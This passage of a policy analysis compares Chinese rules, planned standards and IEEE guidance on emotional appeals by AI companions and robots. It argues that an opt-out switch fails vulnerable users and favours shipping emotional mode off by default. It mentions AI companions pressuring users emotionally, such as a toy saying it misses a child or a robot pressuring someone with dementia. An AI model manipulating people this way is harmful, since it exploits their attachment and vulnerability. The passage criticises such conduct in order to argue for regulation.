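Among the laws in force, China's rule for children under 14 comes closest to a default restriction, because a provider may not offer its service until a guardian consents. But the guardian consents to the service as a whole. A mother who wants a toy that tells her son stories can't use this rule to accept the stories and stop the toy from saying it misses him. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent.

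For adults, only the planned rule on intimate contact would require the company to get permission first. IEEE's recommendation that users opt in to manipulation by intimate systems goes further, but it isn't binding.

By contrast, the one-click off switch in China's planned standard is an opt-out, so the robot may use emotional appeals until the user objects. To object, she has to know the switch exists, recognise that the robot is pressuring her, and press the switch, perhaps while the robot is facing her. Someone with dementia may be unable to do any of these things.

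The switch could still become part of a real default restriction with very little engineering. The ministry would only need to require that robots ship with emotional mode off and that the user, not the seller, turns it on.
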